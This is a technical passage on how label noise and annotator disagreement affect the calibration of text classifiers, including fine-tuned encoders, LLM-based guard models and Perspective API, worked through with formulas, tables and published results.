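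In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini, Rozza and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels for one sentiment in a set of film reviews and either 10% or 40% for the other. The accuracy of a simple network fell from 86.7% to 85.0% with 10% flipped, and to 58.1% with 40%. According to the formula, the classifier recognises a review with the second sentiment only if the true probability of that sentiment is above 0.53 in the first case and above 0.82 in the second, which probably explains much of the difference.

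When there are several classes, labellers who confuse one class with another can change which class scores highest. Suppose a report has a 55% chance of being about privacy, 30% fraud and 15% something else, and labellers record 40% of privacy reports as fraud. The scores are then 0.33 for privacy, 0.52 for fraud and 0.15 for the rest, so the classifier chooses fraud even though privacy is more likely.

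Text-dependent noise can also change the ranking. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) study labellers whose error rate varies from text to text but is the same for positives and negatives. They prove that a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right decisions if the error rate is always below 0.5, but that this holds for no other threshold. For example, 30% of the ambiguous reports might be positive, but only 2% of the reports about something else. If labellers judged the ambiguous reports perfectly but skimmed the others and got 35% of them wrong, the ambiguous reports would score 0.30 and the others 0.356. Both scores are correctly below 0.5, but anybody reading from the top of the list would start with the reports that are less likely to be positive.

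The ranking stays correct if labellers make mistakes most often on texts with a true probability near 0.5 and less often towards 0 or 1. If positives and negatives have different error rates, there is also a condition on how the difference varies. Menon and colleagues consider this a reasonable model of human labelling, since people make more mistakes on harder cases. This model is less plausible when the mistakes come from haste, a keyword rule or a badly translated instruction.

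### Inverting the formula

Anyone who knows a and b can calculate the true probability from the score:

p(x) = (q(x) − a) / (b − a).

For a fairly plain report, this is (0.725 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.90. The method also works with several classes if the noise matrix has an inverse. This matrix lists how often labellers record each class as each other class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* (Zhang, Lee and Agarwal, 2021) recommends training the classifier as usual and correcting its output afterwards. On two image collections, this was about as accurate as methods that change the training.

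As with missing labels, the scores must first be calibrated to the recorded labels. Recalibrating on held-out labels with the same faults is therefore the right first step here, although it is misleading on its own.

Even then, a real classifier will give some scores outside the range that the noise rates allow. With the archive's noise rates, the correction turns a score of 0.03 into −0.03 and a score of 0.85 into 1.07. Zhang and colleagues only need to choose a class, so impossible probabilities do not matter to them. Someone who wants probabilities has to replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

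Dividing by b − a also magnifies errors in the scores. If a score is off by 0.03, the corrected score is off by 0.04 when b − a is 0.75 and by 0.10 when b − a is 0.30. In simulations with five classes, Zhang and colleagues found that the closer the noise matrix was to having no inverse, the more training data the classifier generally needed to reach the same accuracy.

If the noise depends on the text, correcting the scores with overall rates can make them worse. Suppose labellers mislabel 1% of the reports about something else, 20% of the ambiguous ones and 5% of the fairly plain ones, in both directions. Over the whole archive, a is then 0.06 and b is 0.88.

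| Kind of report | True probability | Score | Corrected with overall rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about something else | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Fairly plain | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The correction, with the negative value replaced by zero, raises the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.034 to 0.046. The formula would work with separate rates for each kind of report.

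### Correcting the loss during training

Natarajan and colleagues build the correction into the loss so that its average over the labelling errors equals the loss on the true labels. For log loss, this amounts to replacing the labels 1 and 0 with

(1 − a) / (b − a) and −a / (b − a),

which are 1.267 and −0.067 in the archive. Among the 1,000 fairly plain reports, 725 have a positive recorded label and 275 a negative one. The corrected labels add up to 725 × 1.267 − 275 × 0.067 = 900, so the loss is lowest at a score of 0.90. With a = 0, the calculation is the same as weighting marked positives by 1/b to make up for missing labels.

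When a recorded positive has a label above 1, its loss falls without limit as its score approaches 1, so a network that can memorise its training texts can keep lowering the loss without learning anything. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the corrected loss only after training, to fit temperature or Platt scaling, and restricts the fit to keep the scores away from 0 and 1.

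Patrini and colleagues extend this method to several classes and call it backward correction. They also propose forward correction, which changes the prediction instead of the label. During training, the noise formula converts the network's output s to a + (b − a)s, and ordinary log loss compares the result with the recorded label. For fairly plain reports, the loss is lowest when 0.05 + 0.75s = 0.725, so s is again 0.90. After training, the engineer removes the conversion and uses s as the score. This score always lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is never negative.

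On the film reviews with 5% and 40% of labels flipped, both methods recovered most of the lost accuracy:

| Training method | Simple network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.1% | 71.4% |
| Backward, known noise rates | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Forward, known noise rates | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Backward, estimated noise rates | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Forward, estimated noise rates | 73.0% | 84.2% |
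| No added errors | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Patrini and colleagues chose the label errors themselves and made them class-conditional, as the method assumes. They measured only accuracy, which is weak evidence of whether the scores are good probabilities.

Another method from Natarajan and colleagues gives correct decisions but incorrect probabilities. It weights recorded positives by 1 − (a + b) / 2 and recorded negatives by (a + b) / 2, here 0.575 and 0.425. With these weights, 0.5 is exactly the right cutoff for decisions, but the scores for the three kinds of report, 0.09, 0.34 and 0.78, are not their true probabilities.

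### What a wrong noise rate does

Natarajan and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed noise rates are off by 0.1 to 0.4. On six benchmark datasets, accuracy mostly stayed close to what it was with the correct rates, and they call their methods fairly robust. Corrected probabilities are more sensitive. These are the results of inverting the archive's scores with various assumed rates:

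| Assumed a | Assumed b | Corrected scores for the three kinds | Implied number of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (correct) | 0.80 (correct) | 0.02, 0.30, 0.90 | 1,920 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02, 0.35, 1.04 | 2,215 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.02, 0.26, 0.79 | 1,694 |
| 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.08, 0.34, 0.91 | 2,425 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.05, 0.25, 0.89 | 1,343 |

A small error in b shifts the corrected score by about p(x) / (b − a) times the error, so it matters most for texts that are probably positive. For an error in a, the factor is (1 − p(x)) / (b − a), which is largest for texts that are probably negative. Most collections consist mainly of such texts, so a small error in a can badly distort a count of positives. For example, setting a to 0 when labellers mark 5% of negatives as positive adds about 500 to the estimated number of positives in the archive.

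### Why the recorded labels cannot settle the noise rates

As with missing labels alone, quite different rates fit the same recorded labels:

| a | b | True probabilities of the three kinds | Number of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.065, 0.275, 0.725 | 1,940 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.02, 0.30, 0.90 | 1,920 |
| 0 | 0.725 | 0.09, 0.38, 1.00 | 2,676 |
| 0.065 | 1 | 0.00, 0.22, 0.71 | 1,380 |

Any value of a at or below the lowest correct score will work, as will any value of b at or above the highest. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states that, in general, nobody can estimate both the noise rates and the true probabilities from recorded labels without a further assumption.

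Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, prove that even when the prevalence is known and the noise is class-conditional, for some texts the data do not determine which class is more probable. Suppose an analyst knows that 19.2% of the archive is positive. Let a be the share of true negatives labelled positive, and b the share of true positives labelled positive. The recorded labels are still consistent with both a = 0.0025, b = 1 and a = 0.065, b = 0.737. A new report that scores 0.45 would have a true probability of 0.45 under the first pair of rates and 0.57 under the second.

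The one exception is a category whose two classes are equally common. The share of positive recorded labels is then (a + b) / 2, which is also the score of a text with a true probability of 0.5. The analyst can use that share as the threshold without knowing a or b, but she still can't recover the probabilities. Bakshi and Maity add that she cannot tell from the recorded labels whether the classes are equally common.

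Methods that estimate the rates need an extra assumption. Patrini and colleagues assume that each class has some perfect examples, texts that could not belong to any other class. For a yes-or-no category, the lowest score then estimates a and the highest estimates b. The archive has no perfect examples, so the resulting estimates of 0.065 for a and 0.725 for b are wrong, as are the corrected scores of 0, 0.32 and 1 based on them.

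With several classes, the method can pick the wrong examples. In one of Patrini and colleagues' experiments, 60% of the pictures of a 2 were labelled 7, and 60% of the pictures of a 7 were labelled 1. A clear 2 was therefore more likely to be labelled 7 than a clear 7 was, so the search for a perfect 7 would find a 2. Forward correction reached 97.3% accuracy in this experiment with the known noise rates and 64.9% with the estimated ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that the search fails whenever labellers give a label more often to some other class than to its own. They propose repeating the estimate with the corrected scores, which often helped in their tests but is not guaranteed to work.

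Penso (2025) notes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that perfect examples are often unavailable, and instead uses a method that learns the noise matrix and the classifier together, with a penalty that favours a matrix with a small determinant. For two classes the determinant is b − a, so the penalty favours the narrowest range that fits the scores, which in the archive is again 0.065 to 0.725.

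*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) compares each example's label with those of its two nearest neighbours. If similar examples share a true class, disagreements among their labels show how often labellers make mistakes. But similar ambiguous reports often have different true labels, so the method would count some correct labels as errors. When texts can belong to several categories, *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses the correlations between categories to estimate how often labels are wrong.

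Relabelling a random sample avoids these assumptions but gives imprecise estimates. In a sample of 500 reports, an auditor might find that labellers had marked 20 of 404 negatives and 77 of 96 positives as positive. The 95% intervals for these rates are 0.03 to 0.08 for a and 0.71 to 0.87 for b, so the corrected score of a fairly clear report could be anywhere from about 0.82 to 1.

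## What label errors do to the scores of trained language models

The formulas for wrong labels describe a classifier that has learned the recorded frequencies exactly. Developers make many text classifiers by taking a language model pretrained on a huge amount of ordinary text and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples, often only a few thousand. Such a model has hundreds of millions of weights, so it can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, as well as learn frequencies.

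The two tendencies move scores in opposite directions. In the archive with errors in both directions, 725 of the 1,000 fairly plain reports have a positive recorded label, although 900 are truly positive. A classifier that learns the frequency of positive labels gives all such reports a score of 0.725. Suppose another classifier memorises every label and gives each new report the label of the most similar training report. It scores about 72.5% of new fairly plain reports near 1 and the rest near 0, even though 90% of the reports in each group are positive. The average score is still 0.725, but the average gap between the score and the true frequency of 0.9 grows from 0.175 to 0.32.

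### Phases of training and early stopping

Whether a language model reproduces wrong labels depends partly on how long it is trained. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find names in news text after randomly changing up to half of the labels, and observed three phases. In the first, "fitting", BERT learned general patterns and improved quickly on both training and held-out text. In the second, "settling", its performance stayed level, and it did not reproduce the wrong labels. In the third, "memorisation", it began to reproduce them, and its performance on held-out text fell.

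The settling phase was shorter when more labels were wrong. During that phase, mislabelling 30% of the data lowered performance by only 0.9%. A network with the same design but random starting weights had no settling phase, so Tänzer and colleagues attribute the phase to pretraining.

Early stopping is the usual protection against memorisation. The engineer regularly tests the classifier on held-out texts during training and keeps the version that did best. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, found that this often works even if the held-out labels have the same errors as the training labels. This is expected when the errors are evenly spread, because the more accurate version still agrees with more of the held-out labels. For example, if random flips affect 40% of the labels in a collection with four classes, a version that is right about 90% of the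 texts agrees with 55% of the held-out labels, and one that is right about 80% agrees with 51%.

But even with early stopping, training still pulls the scores towards the recorded frequencies. At best, early stopping keeps a version of the model whose scores are close to q(x), the recorded probability. The measure used to decide when to stop also matters, because accuracy can keep improving after log loss has begun to get worse, as in the training run that Guo and colleagues described. Log loss is therefore the better stopping measure for an engineer who needs probabilities.

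Researchers disagree about how early memorisation begins. In *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT on newsgroup posts and news stories with 20% wrong labels. Even early in training, BERT was about as confident on the mislabelled training texts as on the others. They conclude that pretrained models easily memorise wrong labels, such as "hardware" for a post about cars. Zhu and colleagues found almost the opposite on the same collection of news stories. Although 70% of the labels were wrong, BERT's losses still separated wrong labels from correct ones with an area under the ROC curve above 0.90 when early stopping ended training.

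The studies' measures may explain part of the conflict. High confidence on a mislabelled text is a sign of memorisation only if the classifier is confident in the wrong label recorded for it. A classifier that confidently chose the correct class would have an equally high top score, but a high loss on the recorded label. Both studies took these measurements on training texts, so neither result shows how confident the classifier is on new texts.

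An auditor who has found some wrong labels can check whether the classifier memorised them by training a second classifier without the mislabelled texts and comparing the two classifiers' scores for those texts. If the first classifier's scores favour the wrong labels and the second's do not, the first has probably memorised them.

### An encoder trained on deliberately corrupted labels

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, which two researchers at Intel published in November 2026, measures accuracy and confidence on new texts. They fine-tuned Laya, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Laya takes a message, a question (such as which department should handle a support ticket) and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability.

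A language model wrote 2,818 messages for training and 1,065 for testing, each to fit a given answer. It then answered the questions without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the messages for which its answer matched the intended one. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. In most noisy runs, a wrong label could be any of the other options. In one run, it was always the option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to confuse with the right answer. For example, a login question was labelled as a password question.

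| Training labels | Accuracy | Average top score | Score minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (four runs) | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10% random flips | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20% random flips | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40% random flips | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20% flips to the most confusable option | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

The clean models were overconfident, and every noisy model in the table was underconfident. With 40% random flips, accuracy fell by about 9 points but the average top score fell by 40. With 10% flips, accuracy barely changed and ECE was slightly lower than for the clean models, so an engineer who checked only those two metrics could easily miss the label errors. ECE averages absolute gaps, so it is about the same whether scores are 7 points too high or 6 points too low.

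The underconfidence is close to what the formula for wrong labels predicts. With 20% random flips, the model chose the correct answer for 83.5% of messages, and its average top score was 71%. If the test labels had been corrupted in the same way, about four fifths of those correct answers would still have counted as correct, along with a few wrong answers that happened to match a flipped label. The model would then have agreed with about 68% of the labels. The same calculation gives about 79% for 10% flips and 51% for 40% flips, again about 3 points below the average top score. The noisy models would therefore have looked slightly overconfident if judged against equally faulty labels. The pull towards the recorded frequencies clearly dominated in these runs. The remaining 3 points could come from memorisation, but the clean models were overconfident too, and the researchers did not measure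 how well the models had fitted the wrong training labels.

Flipping labels to the most confusable option lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for the same share of random flips. On the question with 12 topics, 20% random flips move fewer than 2% of login questions to each of the other topics, whereas the confusable flips move all 20% to "password". Concentrating the errors on one wrong option can make it the most probable, as with the privacy reports that labellers recorded as fraud. Random flips in theory leave the options in the same order of probability, so the 3.4-point drop must come from imperfect learning.

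Real labelling errors may more closely resemble the confusable kind. When the researchers had a different language model label the test messages, it disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. On questions with named options, it chose the confusable option in 16 of its 33 disagreements (48%), compared with about 27% expected from picking a wrong option at random.

The study has several limits:

- Each noisy condition had only one run. With half of the training messages, 20% random flips raised the ECE only from 5.9% to 7.4%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.
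- The messages are synthetic, and the same language model wrote the training and test sets. People make more mistakes on some texts than on others, which neither kind of flip imitates.
- The researchers used the test set to find the most confusable options, which may have made those flips look more harmful than they are.
- Laya's training procedure ends with temperature scaling on a tenth of the training messages, whose labels had the same flips.

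The cause of the underconfidence is hard to identify because training on wrong labels and recalibrating on wrong labels both move scores towards q(x), and no run separated the two effects. *LWCal* (2026) reports that on tabular data, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can also become unreliable when the calibration labels are wrong. It proposes giving less weight to calibration examples whose labels contradict the classifier's score. This probably helps when most categories are clear-cut. In the archive, however, it would also give less weight to correct positive labels on ambiguous reports, because a positive label contradicts a score of 0.30.

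In two further runs, long training distorted the scores even though the labels were clean. With 143 training messages, making 54 passes through them instead of four raised the ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, a difference that could be chance. With 564 messages, 20 passes raised the ECE from 5.3% to 13.1%.

Good calibration on messages from one source is also weak evidence of good calibration on messages from another. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested Laya on moderation decisions in online communities and found that its confidence often failed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Recalibration can't fix this because it hardly changes how the answers rank by confidence.

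### Robust accuracy does not mean reliable scores

Most claims that pretrained models withstand wrong labels are based on measures of correct decisions. Tänzer and colleagues measured F1, and Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy, which fell by only about 10% on news stories when 70% of the training labels were wrong.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) provides a more recent example in LeanGuard, which detects harmful prompts and replies and is built on the same encoder as Laya. Randomly flipping 30% of the training labels lowered its F1 from 83.0 to 80.6. Na trained it in a single pass over 127,465 conversations, which gave it little opportunity to memorise the wrong labels.

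Results like these are weak evidence about the scores, because evenly spread label errors can distort the scores without changing which class scores highest. Na measured only F1 in this experiment, but after training with 30% of labels randomly flipped, LeanGuard's scores could be off by up to 30 percentage points on the clearest texts if read as probabilities.

Pretraining does seem to protect accuracy. In the Intel study, a simple classifier based on word and letter counts lost 19.5 points of accuracy when 40% of the labels were randomly flipped, more than twice as much as Laya did.

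The protection is much weaker when the errors depend on the text. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on news in two African languages, Hausa and Yorùbá, with labels from keyword lists. One rule assigned texts to "Africa" by looking for the names of African countries and their capitals. Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, repeated the test on the same collections:

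| Language | Wrong training labels | Accuracy with clean labels | Accuracy with keyword labels | Best method for handling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 50% | 82.7% | 47.0% | 49.3% |
| Yorùbá | 33% | 76.2% | 64.7% | 68.1% |

The best method trains two classifiers together, mainly on examples where they agree. It recovers little of the loss, perhaps because both learn the keyword rule.

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. When early stopping ended the training, randomly flipped labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones. The losses overlapped much more when the labels came from keywords, so BERT was learning the wrong and correct labels at similar rates. A keyword rule that always produces the same mistake creates a pattern that also holds for new texts, so learning it is not quite memorisation.

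Systematic errors of this kind can leave a classifier confident in the wrong label. If every text that names an African capital is labelled "Africa", a classifier that has learned its task correctly will give such texts a score close to 1 for "Africa", even when they are about football or business. Early stopping can't help, because the classifier learns this rule along with the other general patterns. Neither study of the African news measured confidence, so this remains a prediction from theory. The African collections also have only 1,340 and 2,045 training texts, compared with 108,000 in the English news collection, so the kind of error may not explain the whole difference in robustness.

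### Overconfident guard models

Guard models are guardrails built on language models. Most of them answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the combined probability of both words. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on replies. Three of the four guards whose scores the paper plotted gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence.

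Newer measurements still show overconfidence, though the amount varies. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares four guards with six general-purpose language models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. On items unlike the guards' training data, the guards had an average ECE of 0.13 and the general-purpose models had 0.205. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for its own guard.

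Alone, random errors in the training labels would normally make scores too cautious, as they did with Laya. They could have made the guards overconfident only if the guards had memorised them. Systematic errors could have caused the overconfidence without memorisation, but several other causes are at least as plausible.

All six general-purpose models in Hu's comparison were also overconfident, although none had specialised moderation training. This is one reason to look for causes beyond the labels. The worst of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE was 0.73 on the harmless items and 0.03 on the harmful ones. All six models had a lower ECE when they wrote down their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 than when Hu used the probabilities of the answer words. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 0.127 to 0.040.

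A guard's design can also push its scores towards 0 or 1. Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and that reasoning leaves little doubt about which answer word will follow. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of such a guard's scores were practically 0 or 1. A guard that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

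Na's comparison makes it harder to attribute this to labels, because LeanGuard and a reasoning guard were trained on the same corpus. When Na set the thresholds so that each model flagged 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. These figures measure ranking, not calibration, but they show that two models trained on the same labels can score texts very differently.

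Lek and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a guard only for predicting the right verdict. A guard can meet this objective by reacting to a few telling words, such as "credit card details", regardless of the rest of the prompt. Their own guard instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and compares the two. This guard's lower ECE fits their explanation but does not prove it, since the guards compared also differ in their underlying models and training data.

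Liu and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts too. The first Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was blank and 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe". They also had Llama Guard 3 classify blank replies, which should always count as safe. It gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones, so its scores partly reflected the prompt instead of the reply.

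A guard's calibration also varies with the texts it classifies, even though its training labels stay the same. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules, it was 34.9%, despite an F1 of 92.8%. One of the HarmBench guards had an ECE of 3.0% on replies from the chatbot Qwen and 30.1% on replies from the chatbot Solar.

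This variation also limits recalibration. Hu fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the items, which reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Liu and colleagues instead fitted the temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the others, and WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%.

Finally, some of the measured overconfidence may come from the benchmarks, whose labels contain errors and follow different policies. For example, ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm and missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers 14. A guard that applies its own policy correctly can still look overconfident on a benchmark with a broader policy.

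To find out how much the training labels contribute, researchers would have to train the same guard on the original labels and on corrected ones, then compare the scores on carefully checked test texts. Na's experiment with flipped labels has nearly this design, but Na did not report LeanGuard's calibration at each noise level, which would have shown how random label errors affect a guard's scores.

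## Reading scores when annotators disagree

Careful checking settles the labels of test texts only if the checkers agree. For categories such as "toxic" or "harmful advice", they often disagree even after discussion, and a score can then mean several things.

So far, the true probability of 0.30 for the archive's 3,000 ambiguous reports has meant that 900 of them describe harmful advice and 2,100 do not. It could instead mean that 30% of readers would call each report harmful. A majority vote among all readers would then mark none of the 3,000 as positive.

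### Three meanings of 0.7

Suppose a classifier gives a comment a score of 0.7. This could be:

- the chance that a definite fact holds, for instance that the writer is under 18;
- the share of readers who would say yes, for instance that the comment is toxic;
- the chance that a majority of readers would say yes.

If exactly 70% of readers would call a comment toxic, the correct score for whether the majority would call it toxic is 1. Readers' opinions can also differ from the facts. If 70% of readers guess that a writer is under 18, the chance that they are right depends on how well people can judge age from a comment, and it could be far from 70%.

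What a classifier learns depends on how the engineers combined the annotators' answers. If they use the share of "yes" answers as the label, log loss is lowest at the share of readers who would say yes. If they take a majority vote, it is lowest at the chance that such a panel votes yes:

| Share of readers who would say yes | Majority of 3 annotators | Majority of 5 annotators | Majority of all readers |
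|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |

These figures assume that the annotators are a random sample of readers. Voting pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, and larger panels push them further. Anyone who treats such a score as the share of readers who would choose the label will underestimate how much people disagree.

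### Perspective API

The best-known score defined by how readers perceive a text comes from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool.

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, describes the score as a probability. In its example, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.

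The training labels fit this definition. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that between three and ten crowd workers judged each comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic. If six out of ten did, the label was 0.6.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the scores do not correspond to agreement among annotators. They cite Jigsaw's technical documentation, according to which Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. If the scores are correct on such a set, adjusting the odds for a forum where 10% of comments are toxic lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.5 and a score of 0.7 to 0.21. The instructions also allowed annotators to mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, whereas the public definition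 requires both. These are good reasons for doubt, but Hartmann and colleagues do not measure how far the scores are from the share of readers who would call a comment toxic.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared the scores with readers' ratings. It counted a comment as toxic if the median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher. Toxic comments became more common as the score rose, but they made up only about half of the comments that scored above 0.9, and less than half in every lower band. This does not quite test Jigsaw's definition, because ratings of "slightly toxic" counted against a comment being toxic. If the scores above 0.9 were right by that definition, at least nine in ten readers perceived those comments as toxic, and a large share of them must have found the comments only slightly toxic. Some scores were certainly too high.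 The comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic.

Even when a score correctly predicts the share of readers who would apply a label, that share depends on who the readers are. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused such differences.

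### What research lost by depending on one scorer

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers evaluated it as a classifier. In 50 they used it to measure online discussion, in 29 to filter training data for language models, and in 61 to evaluate such models. The other 18 were critiques.

Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers or a complete record of the changes. Retraining was reasonable because insults and readers' reactions to them change, but a researcher who saw toxicity scores fall between two years could not tell whether people had become politer or the classifier had changed. When another group rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language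 models on a toxicity benchmark.

Many studies reduced the score to a yes or no, often at a cut-off of 0.7 and often without reporting the cut-off. By Jigsaw's interpretation, a comment that scores 0.7 would not seem toxic to three in ten readers. Some researchers also used Perspective both to label training data and to evaluate the resulting models, so models that reproduced Perspective's mistakes scored well. Others used the score to measure incivility, which it was not measuring. Compared with human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of Congress, its best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

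After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements on new text or check the old ones, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors may be no better.

### How a correct score fails a calibration test

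If 70% of annotators call each of 100 comments toxic, a model that scores every comment at 0.7 matches that share exactly. But the majority label for every comment is "toxic", so the share of positives is 1 and the ECE is |1 − 0.7| = 0.3. To reach an ECE of zero, the model would have to score every comment at 1, which would not reflect the 30% of annotators who disagree.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* and test it on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The creators of ChaosNLI chose pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Baan and colleagues calculated that a classifier that gave the exact distribution of the 100 answers for each pair would have an ECE of 0.25 against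 the majority labels, because the majority answer had only about 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned for the task, had a lower ECE of 0.14, even though it chose the majority answer for only 74% of the pairs.

One proposed measure is the distance between the model's scores and the annotators' answers, calculated separately for each text. For a yes-or-no category, this is the gap between the score and the share of annotators who said yes. With several classes, it is half the sum of the gaps for each class. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer texts had very large distances, but fewer also had distances near zero.

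Unlike ECE, this distance detects a model that gives every text the same score. If all annotators call 70 comments toxic and none call another 30 toxic, a model that scores all 100 at 0.7 has an ECE of zero but an average distance of 0.42.

But the distance requires many annotations per text. Three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If 70% of readers would call a comment toxic, a perfect score of 0.7 would differ from the share among three annotators by 0.21 on average, purely by chance. With 100 annotators, the average difference would be about 0.04.

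### Recalibrating on majority labels

Another option is to keep ECE and change the labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) replace each majority label with an answer drawn at random from the annotators' answers, and average the ECE over 100 such draws. In the example with 100 comments, about 70 of the drawn answers are "toxic", so a model that always outputs 0.7 has an ECE close to zero.

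They use this measure to show that temperature scaling goes wrong when engineers fit it to majority labels. Suppose a classifier gives the 100 comments a logit of 1.5, which is a score of 0.82. Every majority label is "toxic", so the loss at score s is −ln(s), which keeps falling as s rises towards 1. These comments therefore pull the temperature T down, which makes the scores more extreme. If the engineers fit to the annotators' own answers instead, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.7, which requires a T of 1.77.

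T does not fall to zero, because other texts, including those the classifier gets wrong, also affect it. But Tao and colleagues prove that T ends up lower than the value the annotators' answers would give, assuming that the classifier chooses the majority's answer on the disputed texts and scores that answer higher than the share of annotators who gave it.

In a synthetic test, the data points fell into three groups. The class was certain in two groups, but in the middle one, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another. A small network was trained on the majority labels, and its temperature was then fitted to more majority labels. Temperature scaling cut the error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the annotator distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. Platt scaling gave almost the same result. If the three groups are equally large, an error of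 9.64% is about what one would expect, because scores near 1 are 30 points too high for a third of the data.

The results on real annotators are less drastic. These are the errors against the annotator distribution on ChaosNLI, in percent, for two language models:

| Recalibration | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 10.55 | 11.63 |
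| Temperature fitted to all annotators' answers | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Temperature fitted to one random answer per text | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Temperature fitted to smoothed majority labels | 4.16 | 2.65 |

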